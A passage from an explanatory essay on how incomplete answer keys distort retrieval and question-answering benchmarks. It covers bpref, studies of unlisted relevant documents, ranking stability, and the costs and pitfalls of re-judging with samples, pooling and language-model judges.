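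An answer key can omit far more correct answers than it lists. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) used GPT-4o to re-judge the top 50 results for each query in two medical collections. The average number of relevant documents per query rose from 0.81 to 9.11 in one and from 1.42 to 19.94 in the other. GPT-4o may have marked too many documents as relevant, but the original keys could be close to complete only if it was wrong about most of the new ones.

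Some measures skip unjudged documents. Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees introduced one called bpref in *Retrieval evaluation with incomplete information* (2004). Let R be the number of documents judged relevant to a query. For each relevant document r that the system finds, let n_r be the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, counting at most R. Then

bpref = (1/R) Σ (1 − n_r/R)

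Suppose R = 2 and a system returns five documents in this order: unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, unjudged, relevant. The first relevant document has no judged irrelevant document above it and contributes 1. The second has one above it and contributes 0.5, so bpref is their average, 0.75. If the unjudged documents counted as irrelevant, the result would be 0.25. The drawback is that the system would still score 0.75 if it put fifty unjudged pages of junk at the top.

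An incomplete list of relevant documents can also distort tests of whether a model declines to answer when it should. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, studied tests in which a model answers from the documents that a search returns. It is convenient to label an answer as absent whenever the results include no document listed as relevant. In one of their examples, about why glucose meters detect only glucose, the search returned a document that contained the explanation but was not listed as relevant. A model would be marked wrong for using that document and right for declining to answer.

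Better searches made the problem worse. Kochergin and Konovalov used four search methods on 858 turns of conversation and had a model judge whether the top five documents contained the answer:

| Search quality (nDCG@10) | No listed document in the top five | Of these, share that still contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.44 | 35% | 45% |
| 0.55 | 23% | 68% |
| 0.59 | 18% | 72% |

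A lenient judge could produce this pattern, so they also tested whether another model could answer the questions using the documents. For three of the four methods, among questions where the judge had found an unlisted answer, the model answered 62% to 67% correctly with the documents and only 1% without them. Replacing the convenient labels with the judge's changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of 258 comparisons.

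### When the order survives

Evaluators who keep the simple rule can argue that they mainly want to rank systems, and that gaps in the key don't matter if they affect every system equally. Sometimes filling the gaps does leave the ranking nearly unchanged. For *ProSearch* (2026), a test of searching for laboratory protocols, researchers judged extra results from 19 retrieval systems on 300 queries. The average score rose by 0.025, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.984. The medical and image audits also barely changed the order.

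But whether the gaps are equal depends on the systems as well as the key. The gaps are likely to be unequal if the systems write in different styles, if only some of them helped to build the key, or if one is good enough to find correct answers that the key lacks. Kochergin and Konovalov cite a TREC collection in which 50% of the unjudged documents in an older ranking model's top ten results were relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for newer models that reason about each document. Counting all unjudged documents as irrelevant penalises the newer models more for each one they return.

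Small differences in k can explain small differences in score. Two systems that score 60 and 63 are equally accurate if the key contains 80% of the first system's right answers and 84% of the second's. A gap of that size between two leading models therefore means little until someone has checked the answers missing from the key.

Whether the gaps are random also helps to explain why two results from 2024 appear to conflict. Upadhyay and colleagues deleted relevance judgments at random, keeping as few as 10%, and used language models to fill the gaps. The resulting rankings of systems stayed close to the originals, with Kendall correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 for the two models. Abbasiantaeb (2024), in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?*, studied the gaps that arise when new systems return documents outside the pool. Combining human and model judgments favoured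 or penalised the new systems, depending on the model, and the effect grew with the number of gaps. Abbasiantaeb recommends using the model to judge the whole pool, so that every system is assessed by the same judge.

### What the repairs cost

Re-judging a sample of the rejected answers is usually the best value. If s is a system's score against the key and q is the share of its rejected answers that turn out to be true, then its corrected score is

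s + (1 − s)q

In the opening example, q is 36/46 for system A and 10.5/40.5 for B, and correcting with these values gives the true scores of 90 and 70. If each system had answered 1,000 questions, judging 100 rejected answers from each would estimate its true score with a standard error of about two points. That takes 200 judgments instead of 865. The sample has to include every system, and the judges shouldn't know which system gave which answer. Checking some accepted answers is also worthwhile, since keys contain false entries too.

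The sample corrects the scores but leaves the answer key incomplete. To add missing answers to the key, evaluators can pool the answers of several systems and judge each distinct answer once. The 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested gave about 3,600 answers, but many were the same, so 1,490 judgments covered them all. A new system may still give a correct answer that none of the 12 gave.

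Statistics can help direct scarce expert time. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations between models' results on different questions to flag 50 suspect questions per benchmark, which experts then review. This takes little expert time, but it won't find missing correct answers that only the next system to be evaluated would give.

After repairing an answer key, an evaluator has to re-score every system, because old and new scores aren't comparable. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), adding missing labels raised the share of queries with a relevant result in the top ten for all 25 systems but lowered most systems' nDCG@10. That measure gives each relevant document in the top ten a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1), where i is its rank, and divides the total by the best total possible. A system that finds the only listed document at rank 1 scores 1. If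 evaluators then find that the document at rank 5 is also relevant, along with another outside the top ten, the score for the same results drops to 1.39/2.13 = 0.65.

Model judges make this re-marking affordable, but they can also reverse the ranking of systems. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the judge, it cut the number of wrongly rejected answers from 493 to 149. But it also accepted 30 invented answers from the version of InstructGPT prompted without examples and ranked that version first, whereas people preferred the version prompted with examples. GPT-4, used as the judge, accepted only nine of the invented answers. For long texts, the best of Min and colleagues' automatic checkers came within two points of the human score, but another overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17 points.

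Model judges also choose a third verdict, such as "not enough information", too rarely, even when their instructions allow it, according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026). A human check of 99 verdicts from Saeed and Razniewski's judge, 33 of each kind, reduced the number of refuted claims from 33 to 24. Such errors especially affect a verdict that applies to only 1% of claims.

Kochergin and Konovalov tested the judges for leniency in a simple way that others could copy. They paired each question with documents from a different conversation and had the judges mark whether the documents contained the answer. Qwen3-14B never marked the answer as present, phi-4 did so 4% of the time, and four smaller models did so 7% to 31% of the time. The smaller models' judgments still showed that the convenient labels got worse as search improved, but they were too lenient to measure by how much.
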